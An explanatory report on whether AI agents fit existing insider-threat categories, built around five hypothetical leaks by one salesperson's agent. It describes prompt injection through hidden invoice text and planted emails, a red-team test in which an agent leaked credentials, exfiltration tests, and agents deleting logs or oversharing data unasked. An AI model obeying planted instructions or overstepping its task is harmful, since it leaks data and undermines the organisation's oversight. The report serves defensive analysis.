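# AI Agents and the Categories of Insider Threat

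## Insiders, AI agents and the categories now in use

An insider threat is the potential for someone with authorised access to an organisation, or inside knowledge of it, to harm that organisation, on purpose or not. The person may be an employee, a contractor, a supplier, or a former employee whose password still works. Many companies and government departments run insider-risk programmes, which use staff, rules and monitoring to prevent, detect and respond to such harm. These programmes sort cases by how the person was involved. For example, one employee may copy a customer list to take to a rival, another may email the list to the wrong address, and a third may lose control of an account to a criminal, who downloads the list under the employee's name.

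Employees now also work through AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as files, email and databases. An agent often works with permissions that an employee has given it. If it leaks a customer list, the employee may have told it to, an outsider may have manipulated it, or nobody may have intended the leak. Security specialists disagree about how to treat such cases. Some think the existing categories cover them well enough, some would count the agent itself as an insider, and others see a problem of identities and permissions that no list of insider types will solve.

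### What the official definitions cover

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises operators of critical infrastructure, offers a general definition of insider threat for other organisations to adapt. In *Defining Insider Threats*, an insider is any person with "authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources. The access may have ended, and knowledge alone is enough, so someone who understands the firm's pricing or its weak points qualifies without a login. The threat is the potential for that person to do harm through that access or understanding, and it includes malicious, complacent and unintentional acts.

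The National Insider Threat Task Force, which develops policy and standards for the US government, uses a narrower definition. Its fact sheet describes a threat to national security from someone who "misuses or betrays, wittingly or unwittingly," authorised access to a government resource. It does not mention knowledge without access, or private companies. The *insider threat* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives two versions of the same sentence. One concerns harm to the security of the United States, while the other extends to organisations, their assets and individuals.

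CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied insider cases since 2001, at first with the US Secret Service. *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (Theis, 2020) gives CERT's definition of insider threat as the potential that someone with present or past authorised access will use it, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could damage the organisation. According to Robb's *Insider Threats*, the definition has covered unintentional acts only since March 2017.

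All of these American definitions require access or something close to it, and none requires intent. They also describe the insider as a human being ("person", "someone", "individual", "her/his"), which matters once software holds the access. According to *Decoding Insider Threat*, from the security training organisation SANS, most people think of a trusted individual who does harm on purpose, while many organisations work from a much broader official text. Two colleagues discussing "the insider threat" can therefore mean different groups of people.

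Britain kept the narrow sense of "insider" for longer. *Reducing Insider Risk*, guidance from CPNI, the government's former authority on personnel security, defines an insider as a person who "exploits, or has the intention to exploit ..." for unauthorised purposes. The guidance also mentions employees who cause breaches because they don't know the rules or are under pressure of work. CPNI considered its advice relevant to these employees but did not call them insiders.

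CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), dropped this definition in May 2023. NPSA (2023) now defines an insider as anyone who has, or has had, "authorised access to or knowledge of" the organisation's resources. Other terms now cover harm. "Insider risk" is the likelihood and impact of harm from what insiders do or fail to do. An "insider event" is the activity itself, intentional or not. An "insider threat" is an insider, or group of insiders, that "either intends to or is likely ...".

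NPSA gave several reasons for changing its definition. Its research indicated that people with legitimate access also caused harm unintentionally, and a rapid review of the literature found that most definitions were based on access and did not include malice. CERT and the US government had already changed their definitions in the same direction. The old wording also defined only one term, so people could not distinguish the whole workforce from the individuals within it who become a threat, and they used the words interchangeably.

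The drawback of the change is that "insider" no longer singles anybody out. Martin and Mercer (2025) remark in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on personnel security and AI, that under the new definition "literally everyone is an 'insider'". Strictly, it covers only people with access or knowledge, but for an employer that means the entire staff and many former staff. Martin and Mercer keep a definition closer to the old one, in which an insider is a person who betrays trust. British and American usage of "insider threat" now differs too, since CISA and CERT define it as a potential that exists wherever people have access, while NPSA defines it as a particular person or group.

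NPSA has since built on the broad sense. According to WaterISAC's *UK National Protective Security Authority* (2026), its 2026 guidance places insider activity on a "spectrum of intent" from unintentional to intentional, with the motto "If you have people, you have insider risk". New Zealand's security service, NZSIS, uses the same spectrum in *Secure your team*.

Reveraert and Sauer (2021), in *Redefining insider threats*, argue that definitions based on the intention to cause harm are either too narrow or too broad. They propose basing the definition on whether the insider intended to misuse privileges. A clerk who looks up a celebrity's file out of curiosity would then be a threat even if they meant no harm, but a clerk who mistypes an email address would not.

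### Malicious, negligent, compromised

Practitioners often use a shorter list. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust divides insider incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised. A malicious insider means to do wrong, and a negligent one is careless. A compromised account is a legitimate one that an outsider controls, typically after stealing the password or tricking the employee into revealing it.

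The categories "malicious" and "negligent" describe the employee's state of mind, while "compromised" describes who is operating the account. An employee whose account a criminal has taken over may be careful and loyal, and may not be working when the theft happens.

None of the official definitions above lists the compromised account as a separate type. CISA lists negligent, accidental, intentional, collusive and third-party threats. Collusion means that an insider works with an outsider, and the third parties are mostly contractors and vendors. CISA counts an employee who unknowingly clicks a link or opens an infected attachment in a phishing email as an accidental threat. CERT comes closest to the practitioners' category, but it still classifies the outsider's intrusion under the employee's mistake. Theis divides unintentional threats into accidental disclosure, improperly discarded paper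 records, lost portable equipment, and electronic entry by an outsider through social engineering, which means deceiving someone on the inside.

Each US definition concerns an insider who uses his or her own access, and an intruder with a stolen password is not an insider. The definitions can still cover an insider's mistake that let the intruder in. But if the intruder guessed the password, or found it in data from another company's breach, there may be no mistake at the victim organisation to classify.

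Practitioners still have a good reason to include these cases, because they look alike in monitoring data. Rex Booth, the security chief at the identity-software company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when legitimate credentials are in use, it is very hard to distinguish malice from a simple mistake or a compromised account. An analyst who sees an unusual download does not yet know which label applies. Haber added that many ransomware campaigns now begin with compromised credentials. A programme that ignored compromised credentials would miss a common way in.

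### The seven types in VISTA

Renaud, Warkentin and colleagues (2023) present the most detailed recent scheme in *VISTA*. They thought that dividing insiders only into malicious and unintentional was too coarse to guide anybody's response. They searched two academic databases for work on insider taxonomies since 2013. Of the 696 results, they kept the 102 papers that described different kinds of insider. After merging near-synonyms, they had 19 named types, including the "oblivious", the "depleted" and the "persistent pilferer". They then collected 72 news cases of insiders who had done harm by digital means, to check that the list left nobody out.

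Sorting the 19 types along four dimensions reduces them to seven. The dimensions work roughly as a sequence of questions. The first is whether the person knows the rules, and anyone who does not is untrained. The second is whether the person follows them. People who know and follow the rules but still cause harm are either fallible or disempowered. For those who break the rules, the third question is whether the harm was deliberate or a side effect, and the fourth is what the act was for. If the harm was a side effect, a person who acted for personal benefit is a misbehaver, and one who acted for society is a whistleblower. If the harm was deliberate, a person who acted for a cause is an ideologue, and anyone else is a malicious insider.

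The table pairs each type with one of the news cases and with the response that Renaud, the lead author, recommends in *The Insider Threat*, a short summary of the work.

| Type | What marks it out | A case from the news | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Does not know the rules | An employee lost the company thousands of pounds to phishing; a judge threw out the company's claim because it had not trained the employee | Training |
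| Fallible | Knows the rules but makes mistakes, often when tired or deceived | Callers persuaded Twitter employees to give away their credentials | Lighter workloads and support |
| Disempowered | Sticks to rules that new attacks have overtaken | A UK energy firm lost US$243,000 when criminals imitated its chief executive's voice with AI | Training in how to spot new tricks, with fewer rigid rules |
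| Whistleblower | Breaks rules to expose wrongdoing | Edward Snowden gave data from the US National Security Agency to journalists | An internal reporting channel that leads to action |
| Misbehaver | Breaks rules for convenience or gain | A Boeing employee emailed a confidential spreadsheet home to work on it | Direct engagement with the person |
| Ideologue | Does deliberate harm for a cause | Animal-rights extremists took jobs at companies to obtain photos and videos | Limits on access; attention to signs of discontent |
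| Malicious | Does deliberate harm out of malice | A former Cisco employee deleted 16,000 accounts with credentials that still worked | Limits on access; attention to signs of discontent |

The scheme's four dimensions do not distinguish all of its types. Fallible and disempowered insiders receive identical codes when the researchers group the types, so something else must separate them. "Misbehaver" is a broad type that includes both people who neglect software updates and an employee who paid her bills with customers' credit cards. The taxonomy has no separate type for an account controlled by an outsider. It places the Twitter case under the employees who gave up their credentials and does not cover the people who then used those credentials.

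VISTA is also deliberately limited to human insiders. The researchers note that earlier taxonomies had separated human from non-human threats. They discuss how generative AI helps attackers write convincing messages and makes old security rules obsolete, but they don't cover AI systems with their own access to company files.

Such schemes may not guide daily practice much. As part of the same project, Renaud and colleagues wrote to more than 3,000 senior executives on LinkedIn to ask whether they used insider typologies in their work. Of the 154 who answered, 23 said yes. About one in twenty replied, so the survey cannot give a reliable rate for companies in general. But those who answered were presumably more interested in the subject than most, which makes the low figure more striking. Several respondents complained in their written answers that existing typologies neglect unintentional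 harm.

### What a category decides

In programmes that use categories, the categories affect which warning signs staff look for. Theis lists these signs by type of incident. For fraud, where the usual motive is money, they include heavy debt and a lifestyle beyond the employee's means. An employee about to steal intellectual property has often announced a resignation or tried to get information outside the scope of their job. Saboteurs tend to want revenge, so the signs are quarrels with supervisors, absences and earlier rule-breaking. For unintentional harm, the signs are past breaches of the acceptable-use policy and missed security training.

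These signs are valuable because they appear early. In CERT's collection of cases, behavioural signs were available before any technical trace, and Theis warns that technical indicators alone may reveal an incident only once it is too late to prevent. Theis also presents a model of how insiders come to do harm, adapted by CERT's insider threat centre from a 2015 article by Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers. The model starts with personal predispositions, followed by stress at work or at home and then worrying behaviour, which a clumsy reaction by the employer can make worse. Both the signs and the model assume a human insider, since software does not run up debts or resent a missed promotion.

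The response to an insider also depends on the category assigned, and a wrong category can do damage. More training will not stop a saboteur, who already knows the rules. Punishing an honest mistake is riskier. Renaud and colleagues caution that an employee who feels victimised after a slip may become a malicious insider, a far greater threat than the slip.

Third, the category affects who handles the case. American Security Today's *New CERT 'Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats' Released* says that CERT's guide assigns each recommended practice to some of six groups: human resources, legal, physical security, data owners, information technology and software engineering. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* reports that CISA's January 2026 guidance likewise recommends a team that spans several disciplines.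 Such a team still has to decide who acts first. Suspected theft by an employee needs lawyers and human resources early, because it may end in dismissal or prosecution. If someone has hijacked an employee's account, the employee is more like a witness than a suspect, and the IT staff who can lock the account need to act first.

### Agents and the access they hold

Martin and Mercer distinguish agents, which take actions, from chatbots, which answer questions. Software agents that followed fixed rules date back to the 1960s, but "agent" now usually refers to a system in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, plans the work and uses tools to carry it out.

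For example, an accounts clerk who has to pay the month's suppliers might ask an AI agent, in one sentence, to match the invoices in the clerk's mailbox to the company's purchase orders and prepare the payments for approval. The agent searches the mailbox and opens the attachments. It looks up each order in the purchasing database, notes where the amounts disagree, and fills in a payment form. The clerk does not specify these steps. After each one, the result goes back to the agent's language model, which chooses the next.

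To do this, the agent needs access to the mailbox and the database. With **delegated access**, the clerk passes on permissions so the agent can act on the clerk's behalf. Typically the clerk signs in once and approves a request, and the agent's software then holds a digital pass that the mail system accepts. Unless somebody limits that pass, it may give the agent access to far more than the task requires. The mailbox that holds the invoices may also hold salary letters and emails about a customer dispute, and the agent can read those too.

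The company could instead give the agent its own account, which would be a **non-human identity**, meaning an account or credential that belongs to software rather than a person. Such identities are much older than AI agents. A program that backs up a company's files every night needs one, for example. But the backup program repeats the same operation, whereas an agent has discretion over which files to open. Haber warns in SecureWorld that companies give autonomous agents broad and often permanent permissions, so an agent can expose data or exceed its intended scope without any human intent.

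Perhaps the company has approved no agent, and the clerk, short of time, connects a personal AI subscription to the work mailbox. This is **shadow AI**, the use at work of AI tools that the organisation has not approved. Carl Windsor, the security chief at the network-security company Fortinet, counts unsanctioned AI tools among the routine ways in which insiders lose data, alongside misaddressed emails and USB sticks. Whether a use counts as shadow AI depends on permission and is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. For example, SecureWorld reports that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT. This was not shadow AI, because the Department of Homeland Security had granted a temporary exception, but the documents were just as sensitive.

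The last concept, **prompt injection**, is text placed where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It has no close parallel in older office software. Suppose that one of the invoices comes from a fraudster and contains a line in tiny white letters, invisible to a human reader, instructing any AI system that processes it to replace the supplier's bank details with another account number. The agent's language model receives the clerk's request and the invoice text through the same channel, as words, and has no dependable way to distinguish its user's orders from orders inside a document, so it may follow the hidden line.

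CISA's revised guide of September 2026 covers AI that manipulates or deceives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, but in this case the fraudster deceived the AI agent. The fraudster didn't steal a password and doesn't control an account. The clerk didn't click a link or open an attachment, because the agent did the reading, and the false bank details reached the payment form through the clerk's legitimate access.

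## Five ways an AI agent can be involved in an insider incident

The hidden line in the invoice is one of several ways an agent's access can lead to harm. A single invented event makes them easier to compare. Ruth sells office equipment for a mid-sized company. She uses an AI agent that can read her mailbox, open the company's shared files and query its customer database, all under her login. One Tuesday evening, the agent compiles a file of 4,000 customer records, with names, prices and contract renewal dates, and emails it from her account to an address outside the company.

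All five versions below share those facts, but they differ in who wanted the records leaked, who instructed the agent, and who could have prevented the leak. The agent always uses Ruth's permissions. Some companies instead give agents broader permissions of their own, which would change two of the cases.

### Deliberate direction

Ruth has accepted a job with a competitor. She asks the agent to compile a list of her region's customers, with prices and renewal dates, and send it to her private address. She wants the outcome and gives the instruction, and the access used is hers. Ruth is a departing employee taking a customer list, which insider-risk programmes have always looked for.

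Her employer could have stopped her by blocking large attachments to private addresses. The agent's AI model could also have refused. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, separates this kind of misuse from prompt injection. When the harmful goal is the user's own, there is no injected instruction to resist, so the safety question is whether the model should refuse its user.

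Companies cannot count on an agent to refuse a harmful request. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate computers on 104 harmful tasks, including leaking confidential user information. Newer models had done better than older ones on earlier safety tests, but they posed a higher risk of misuse once they could operate a computer. Those models are now more than a year old, and current ones may behave differently. Ruth's request would still be hard for any model to judge, because salespeople ask for customer lists all the time and she doesn't need to mention the new job.

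An insider may also use an agent to gain access they were never given. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agent that installs security updates and can therefore change files on every company device. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks the agent to install an update and delete security logs in the same request. The insider has no authority over those logs, but the agent deletes them because its own permissions allow it.

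### Careless delegation

Now suppose Ruth is staying. The company has hired a mailing firm to invite customers to a trade fair, and she tells the agent to send the firm whatever it needs. The firm needs only names and addresses, but the agent sends a full export that includes prices.

Nobody wanted the prices disclosed, but Ruth's instruction was so loose that the agent had to guess what she meant, and its permissions let it draw on the whole database. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe it as a common risk that an agent may misread what a person meant when a task is ambiguous or poorly defined.

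Ruth had the best chance to prevent the leak. She could have named the columns she wanted, or read the email before it was sent. Many agents ask for approval before a risky step, but people tend to say yes. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, approved roughly 93% of such requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but Anthropic also found that the more requests people see, the less attention they pay to each. Ruth's employer may also be partly at fault if it connected the agent to the entire database when sales staff need only part of it.

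### Account takeover

In this version, Ruth is asleep when a criminal who has stolen her login through a fake sign-in page opens her agent and asks for the customer list. The criminal wants the outcome and gives the instruction, using Ruth's permissions. As far as the agent can tell, the request comes from her. The company's IT staff could have stopped it with stronger sign-in checks or by noticing an unfamiliar device. Ruth could have helped only by spotting the fake page.

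AI agents make work easier for intruders who have stolen an employee's password. *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes the difference. An intruder used to browse folders with promising names and search the mailbox for useful words, which took time and left a trail of opened files. With Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, the intruder can ask a question in ordinary language and get a summary drawn from everything the employee has permission to open.

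The intruder may be able to access more than the employee could. Some companies run a shared agent under the company's credentials. As *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) explains, people can then obtain material through the agent that they could not open directly. A criminal with a junior developer's login might get source code that the developer never had permission to see.

### Planted instructions

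Ruth asks her agent only to summarise the day's mail. One email, which seems to come from a prospective customer, contains an instruction addressed to AI agents, as the fraudster's invoice did. The instruction is to send customer records to the sender, and Ruth's agent does so.

The outsider wanted the records and wrote the instruction the agent followed, but never had Ruth's password. Ruth's own instruction was harmless, and she could have done little to prevent what followed. Her employer could have required human review before an agent that reads mail from strangers sends anything outside the organization. The agent's developer could have trained the model to resist instructions planted in mail, though no developer has made a model that always resists them.

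Microsoft 365 Copilot has had flaws of this kind. Fortune (2025) reported one that an attacker could trigger by emailing the user, who did not have to click on anything. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes another that required the user to click a malicious link but did not require the attacker to control the account. A user who clicked that link counts as an accidental threat under CISA's categories, but the victim of the earlier flaw did nothing that would qualify.

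Sometimes an employee passes the outsider's instruction to the agent. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee what looked like a routine task for Claude Code, with a harmful step hidden in it, and the employee ran it. When the researchers repeated the task 25 times, the agent sent out login credentials in 24 of the runs. This case doesn't fit neatly into one of the five categories, because a deceiver wrote the instruction, as with planted text, but a person with legitimate access gave it to the agent, as in careless delegation.

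### Unprompted overreach

This time Ruth asks only for a one-page note telling a partner company how many contracts come up for renewal each quarter. The agent writes the note, then attaches the underlying customer records as supporting material. Nobody asked for this or wanted it. Ruth might have caught the attachment if she had checked the email. Her employer could have blocked the agent from sending customer records, and the developer could have trained it to share less.

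*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of AI model and agent software for this behaviour. The 936 tasks used invented data in applications such as email, calendars and shared documents. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update about a candidate. The agent comes across a background check and passes on sensitive details that the manager should not receive.

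The agents completed more than 90% of the tasks, but they also disclosed protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of them on the first run. They were more careful with obviously sensitive data, leaking on average 17.1% of the credit-card details they were supposed to protect, compared with 84.7% of the personal preferences. An agent would probably treat a customer's renewal date more like a preference than a card number.

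These rates are much too high to use as estimates for ordinary offices. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to make oversharing tempting, and kept only those on which another agent had already leaked private information. They also judged the agents by privacy rules the agents had not been shown. The agents therefore broke norms that a sensible employee would be expected to know, but did not disobey an explicit order.

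*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on office tasks and found violations in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. Agents generally leaked more to people within the company than to outsiders, so much overreach may stay inside the organisation, where a programme that watches for data leaving would miss it.

Overreach can be hard to distinguish from careless delegation. Some tasks in *AgentCIScope* ask for a self-contained briefing, which one investigator might consider a clear request and another might read as an invitation to include everything.

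### What changes when an agent does the work

Ruth could have stolen the customer list without an agent. Proofpoint's *Insider Risk in 2026* divides a traditional theft into finding the information, collecting it, packaging it and moving it out, with each step leaving signs that a monitoring team can look for. Proofpoint sells tools for such teams, but the description is reasonable. With an agent, Ruth does not have to know how to query the database or where the price lists are. A thief or an intruder therefore needs less skill and time. Accidents also become more likely, because an employee who never handles the file may not notice what is in it.

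The agent also searches more thoroughly than most people would. Microsoft states that Copilot accesses only data that the user is authorised to access, but employees are often authorised to open far more than they need. Varonis gives the examples of folders left open after old projects and sites that everyone in the company can read. Ruth may never come across a pricing file three levels down in somebody else's project folder, but an agent looking for prices may find it in seconds.

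The agent also moves data from one application to another, as with the clerk's invoices, so Ruth doesn't have to open the database or the mail program herself. If the company has approved the agent, it does all this through approved software and a valid login. There may be no malware or forbidden website to detect, and the theft can look much like ordinary work.

For deliberate theft and account takeover, these are changes of degree, since both crimes existed before agents did. Planted instructions and unprompted overreach depend on the agent more directly, because in those two versions nobody at the company decides to send the records. Without the agent, the records would leave only if a person made that decision.

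### DTEX's test of Claude Cowork

In June 2026 DTEX, which sells software for monitoring insider risk, published a test of how an employee could direct an agent to take data. The test used Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, with a feature that lets users send it commands from a phone. DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* covers two scenarios in detail.

In the first, the agent opened the customer-management system Salesforce in a browser where the user had already signed in. It had Salesforce's AI summarise sales at risk of falling through, then pasted the summary into a draft email in Outlook. In the second, the agent packed selected files into an archive and transferred them through the Cowork app.

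According to CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat*, the researchers used simple, single-turn prompts, meaning one request with no follow-up. They exploited no software flaw. CyberScoop says they spent 10 to 30 minutes preparing to take the data out, while DTEX gives start-to-finish times of 24 minutes for the Salesforce scenario and 10 minutes for the file scenario. The Salesforce scenario stopped at preparation, ending with an unsent draft, but in the file scenario the archive left the computer and went to Anthropic's servers.

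DTEX says the agent could reach company file stores, Outlook, Salesforce and any file the user can open on the computer. Anthropic describes a narrower design, in which Cowork works in a folder the user selects and reaches other services only if the user connects them. Both accounts can be true because the user decides how much access to give. The design therefore protects a careful employee from accidents better than it restrains a dishonest one.

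DTEX's test shows that this misuse is feasible. Plain requests to Cowork, a product already on the market, were enough to gather business data and move it between applications under an employee's login, and other Cowork customers could check this themselves. The test doesn't show how many employees have done this or would want to, and no simulation could. DTEX benefits when companies worry about AI agents, and the first remedy in its advisory is its own product, which would be a good reason to doubt any estimate it gave of how common such misuse is.

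The claims about speed are weaker. Alex Desmond, who directs insider-threat intelligence at DTEX, told CyberScoop that such a sequence had taken a couple of hours six months earlier. But the advisory does not compare the agent with a person doing the same work by hand. Someone who knows Salesforce could probably paste a summary into an email in well under 24 minutes. The agent's main advantage is that the employee can do something else while it works. DTEX also concludes that an agent can go from first search to covering its tracks in under half an hour, although neither scenario includes that last step.

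In the test, DTEX's software could not read the instructions that the researchers sent from the phone. That limitation has since eased. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces a trial service that lets business customers retrieve Cowork's prompts, responses and tool activity.

### The five cases under three labels

"Malicious" fits Ruth the thief, and "compromised" fits the night a criminal used her account. "Negligent" fits the vague request to the mailing firm if the carelessness was hers. If she followed company policy and the IT department had given the agent too much access, calling her negligent would blame the wrong person.

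Planted instructions are harder to classify. Practitioners could stretch "compromised" to cover an agent that an outsider has steered, but the usual response to a compromised account, resetting the password, would fail because nobody has stolen Ruth's password and the malicious email is still in her mailbox for the agent to read again.

Overreach fits the three labels worst. Calling it negligence blames Ruth for a reasonable request, unless she skipped a check her employer required. The employer or the developer may have been careless, but the labels describe an employee or an account. Anthropic, which sorts risks from the developer's side, has one category for model misbehaviour and another for both malicious and careless users.

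| Case | Closest label | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate direction | Malicious | Well: the employee wanted the theft and ordered it |
| Careless delegation | Negligent | Well if the employee was careless; doubtful if the employer set the excessive access |
| Account takeover | Compromised | Well: an outsider operated the employee's account |
| Planted instructions | Compromised | Doubtful: an outsider steered the agent but controlled no account |
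| Unprompted overreach | Negligent | Doubtful: the employee's request may have been reasonable, and no person chose to send the records |

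## The view that existing categories are enough

People who hold this view accept that agents make theft quicker and accidents more likely, but they don't think this calls for a new kind of insider, because the harm is the same. Marshall Heilman, the chief executive of DTEX, the company that tested Claude Cowork, states the position most directly. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Why AI Is Becoming the Enterprise’s Most Dangerous Insider* (2026), he calls the threat "not a new category but a magnified version" of insider risk. He says insider incidents have always happened when someone uses legitimate access in illegitimate ways, whether out of malice, by mistake or because the access was too broad, and that this is still true when AI speeds them up.

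### Access and harm, whatever the tool

The official definitions support Heilman on this point. They define an insider threat by the person's access and the harm that could follow, regardless of the tools used. If Ruth takes the customer list to a competitor, she is an insider threat whether she copied it by hand, saved it to a USB stick or asked an agent to email it.

Recent changes to the definitions also support this view. CERT in 2017 and NPSA in 2023 both expanded their definitions to include unintended harm, so both changes concerned people's state of mind. Companies had by then moved much of their data onto phones and cloud storage, which made it far easier to steal, but neither body created a category for cloud theft. Anyone who wants a category for agents ought to explain how agents differ from cloud storage. Unlike cloud storage, an agent chooses what to send, but this difference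 matters much more for overreach than for Ruth's theft.

Practitioners who responded to CISA's revised guide defined insider risk in similar terms. In *Security Experts Discuss CISA's Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026), Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, said that an insider can be malicious, careless, compromised, coerced or unaware of helping an attacker. He said that all of these people use trusted access in a way that creates risk. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust also named authorised access as the common factor and explicitly included AI agents among those who hold it, but he kept his three categories.

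Haber says that software can be an insider, but he apparently sees no need for a new category, which is a separate question that people often confuse with the first. Heilman takes much the same position, since he calls AI systems "digital employees" and wants companies to treat them as insiders. Both men support keeping the three categories, but neither supports reserving the word "insider" for human beings.

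Heilman also thinks the established method of detection carries over to agents. Before an insider incident, people often change how they work: they log in at odd hours, try new tools or move unusual data. Agents leave traces too, in the prompts they receive, the actions they take and the applications they connect, and a monitoring team can look for changes in those traces as it does with employees. Heilman says such a shift is almost always visible before the incident, but he gives no figures, and his company sells software that looks for these shifts.

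The claim is plausible for an employee who spends weeks preparing a theft through an agent, but much less plausible for planted instructions. Ruth's agent would behave normally until it read the malicious email, and it could send the records out within the same minute.

### Permissions that were already too broad

A second argument, which Cosgrove (2026) makes in the TechRadar opinion article *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, is that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. For example, if an employee's login grants too much access, that problem existed before an agent started using it.

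Centric Consulting's *AI Agents Aren't Creating Security Problems, They're Revealing Them* describes how such mistakes build up. An administrator setting up a new employee copies the permissions of an existing one. People change jobs within the company and keep their old access. Someone shares a folder temporarily and nobody looks at it again. Suppose Ruth moved from purchasing to sales and can still open the supplier contracts, though she has forgotten they exist. Her agent finds them when she asks it about prices, but she, or anyone who stole her password, could have opened them for years before the company bought an agent.

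On this view, the company should review its permissions, which it needed to do anyway. In *Thought for the week*, Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, makes a related point for managers. He quotes a Forbes article that describes agents as "a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form", because an agent that can reach a company database has privileges that need managing like anyone else's. Advocates of identity controls start from the same observation, though some conclude that the list of insider types matters very little.

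The broad access an agent inherits explains how much it can leak, but not why it sends something nobody asked it to send. If the company removed every permission its employees didn't need, Ruth would lose access to the supplier contracts, and the risk of her agent finding them would go too. But she would still need the customer database to do her job, and in the overreach case the agent attached customer records that she had every right to see.

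Centric Consulting also concedes that agents remove the "friction" that used to keep sensitive information buried. That friction worked as a safeguard, though nobody designed it as one, so Cosgrove's title is right about access but too strong about likelihood. People who think existing categories are enough can accept this, because they argue that agents bring more of a known kind of harm.

### Case records

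The third argument for keeping the existing categories is that insider-risk programmes learn from their past cases, and they can only compare those cases over time if staff sort them the same way each year.

Suppose a company recorded 40 negligent incidents last year and 44 this year, and 12 of this year's involved an agent. Under the old categories, negligence rose slightly. If the company moves those 12 into a new "AI agent" category, negligence falls to 32, and the company may wrongly credit its training. The new category has no earlier figures to compare with. It also groups a salesperson's careless instruction with a planted email and a deliberate theft, which have little in common except that an agent was involved.

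The same problem affects published research. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), CISA's revised guide cites an estimate that the average annualised cost of insider incidents rose from $16.2 million to $17.4 million between 2023 and 2024. An increase of about 7% could easily come from a change in what the researchers counted.

Analysts would also have to apply the new category before they knew whether it fit. They may need days to establish whether Ruth, an intruder or an agent chose the file that was downloaded, and they may never find out. Two analysts could classify identical cases differently because one had looked harder for signs of an agent.

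Still, the argument is not enough to support this view. In 2017, CERT expanded its definition to include unintentional harm because the old one left out cases that mattered. That was a far larger change than adding an entry for agents would be. A company can also keep its old labels and separately note when an agent was involved. Ruth's theft then stays under "malicious", last year's figures remain comparable, and the company can also count its agent cases.

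Keeping the old categories can also hide a trend. If agents start to overshare more often after a software update, and staff file each leak as negligence, the records will make employees look more careless. The company may then pay for more training when it should be changing the agent.

### What US agencies did in 2026

Official practice in the United States has mostly followed the existing categories. DITMAC, the insider-threat analysis centre within the Defense Department's counterintelligence and security agency (DCSA), publishes a monthly newsletter, the BTAC Bulletin (DCSA, *DITMAC releases new insider threat podcast*, 2025). The June 2026 bulletin treats shadow AI as a route to unauthorised disclosure, a long-established offence. An employee who pastes a restricted document into an unapproved chatbot has given it to an outside company, much as if they had emailed it to a private address.

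CISA's Insider Threat Mitigation Guide is the more prominent example. The agency published a revised version on 9 September 2026, the first since 2020. Accounts of its AI material differ. *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (Edwards, 2026) summarises CISA's announcement, which mentions AI only as a means of manipulating or deceiving people inside an organisation. SecureWorld and Infosecurity Magazine describe the AI material just as narrowly.

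According to Security Today, the section is broader. It covers AI-generated phishing messages and deepfakes, but also insiders with privileged access, who could poison training data (corrupt the examples from which an AI model learns), alter a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or expose sensitive information through unapproved AI systems. Security Today's account is probably the better guide to the contents because it lists specific threats and recommendations, while the others stay close to the announcement.

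Even in the wider account, there is a person behind every threat. The insider who poisons training data is a saboteur, and the one who uses an unapproved chatbot is careless or malicious. An outsider uses the deepfake to deceive an employee. None of these cases involves an agent misusing delegated access by itself, and SecureWorld notes that the guide is not a framework for governing agents and does not claim to be one.

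CISA wrote the guide for security and human-resources staff, and much of it concerns physical security, workplace violence and how to handle dismissals. CISA could therefore have left agents out even if it thought they needed a category of their own.

CISA has dealt with agents elsewhere. In October 2026 it joined NIST and the National Security Agency in listing ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. CISA left the insider categories unchanged and put the practices in a separate document, which could mean either that the categories are complete or that agents are a separate problem. The guide's omission of agents is therefore no argument against a new category.

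### Ruth's five cases again

The view is strongest in the case where Ruth steals the list. Her employer needs the procedures it already has for people who leave on bad terms, and Security Today reports that CISA's new guide recommends removing their physical and remote access according to risk. The only added step is that someone must also cancel any credentials that let Ruth's agent into company systems. If a criminal gang recruited her, CISA's collusive type already covers the case.

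Careless delegation is nearly as easy. Ruth gave a vague instruction, and the company can teach her to give a precise one. If nobody had shown her how, she fits an existing type in the VISTA scheme, the untrained insider. The guide's advice, as Security Today lists it, also fits this case well: train employees to use AI, secure the tools they have, classify sensitive data and review the agreements that govern the systems. If the company had marked its price data as confidential, the agent's software might have stopped the export before it reached the mailing firm.

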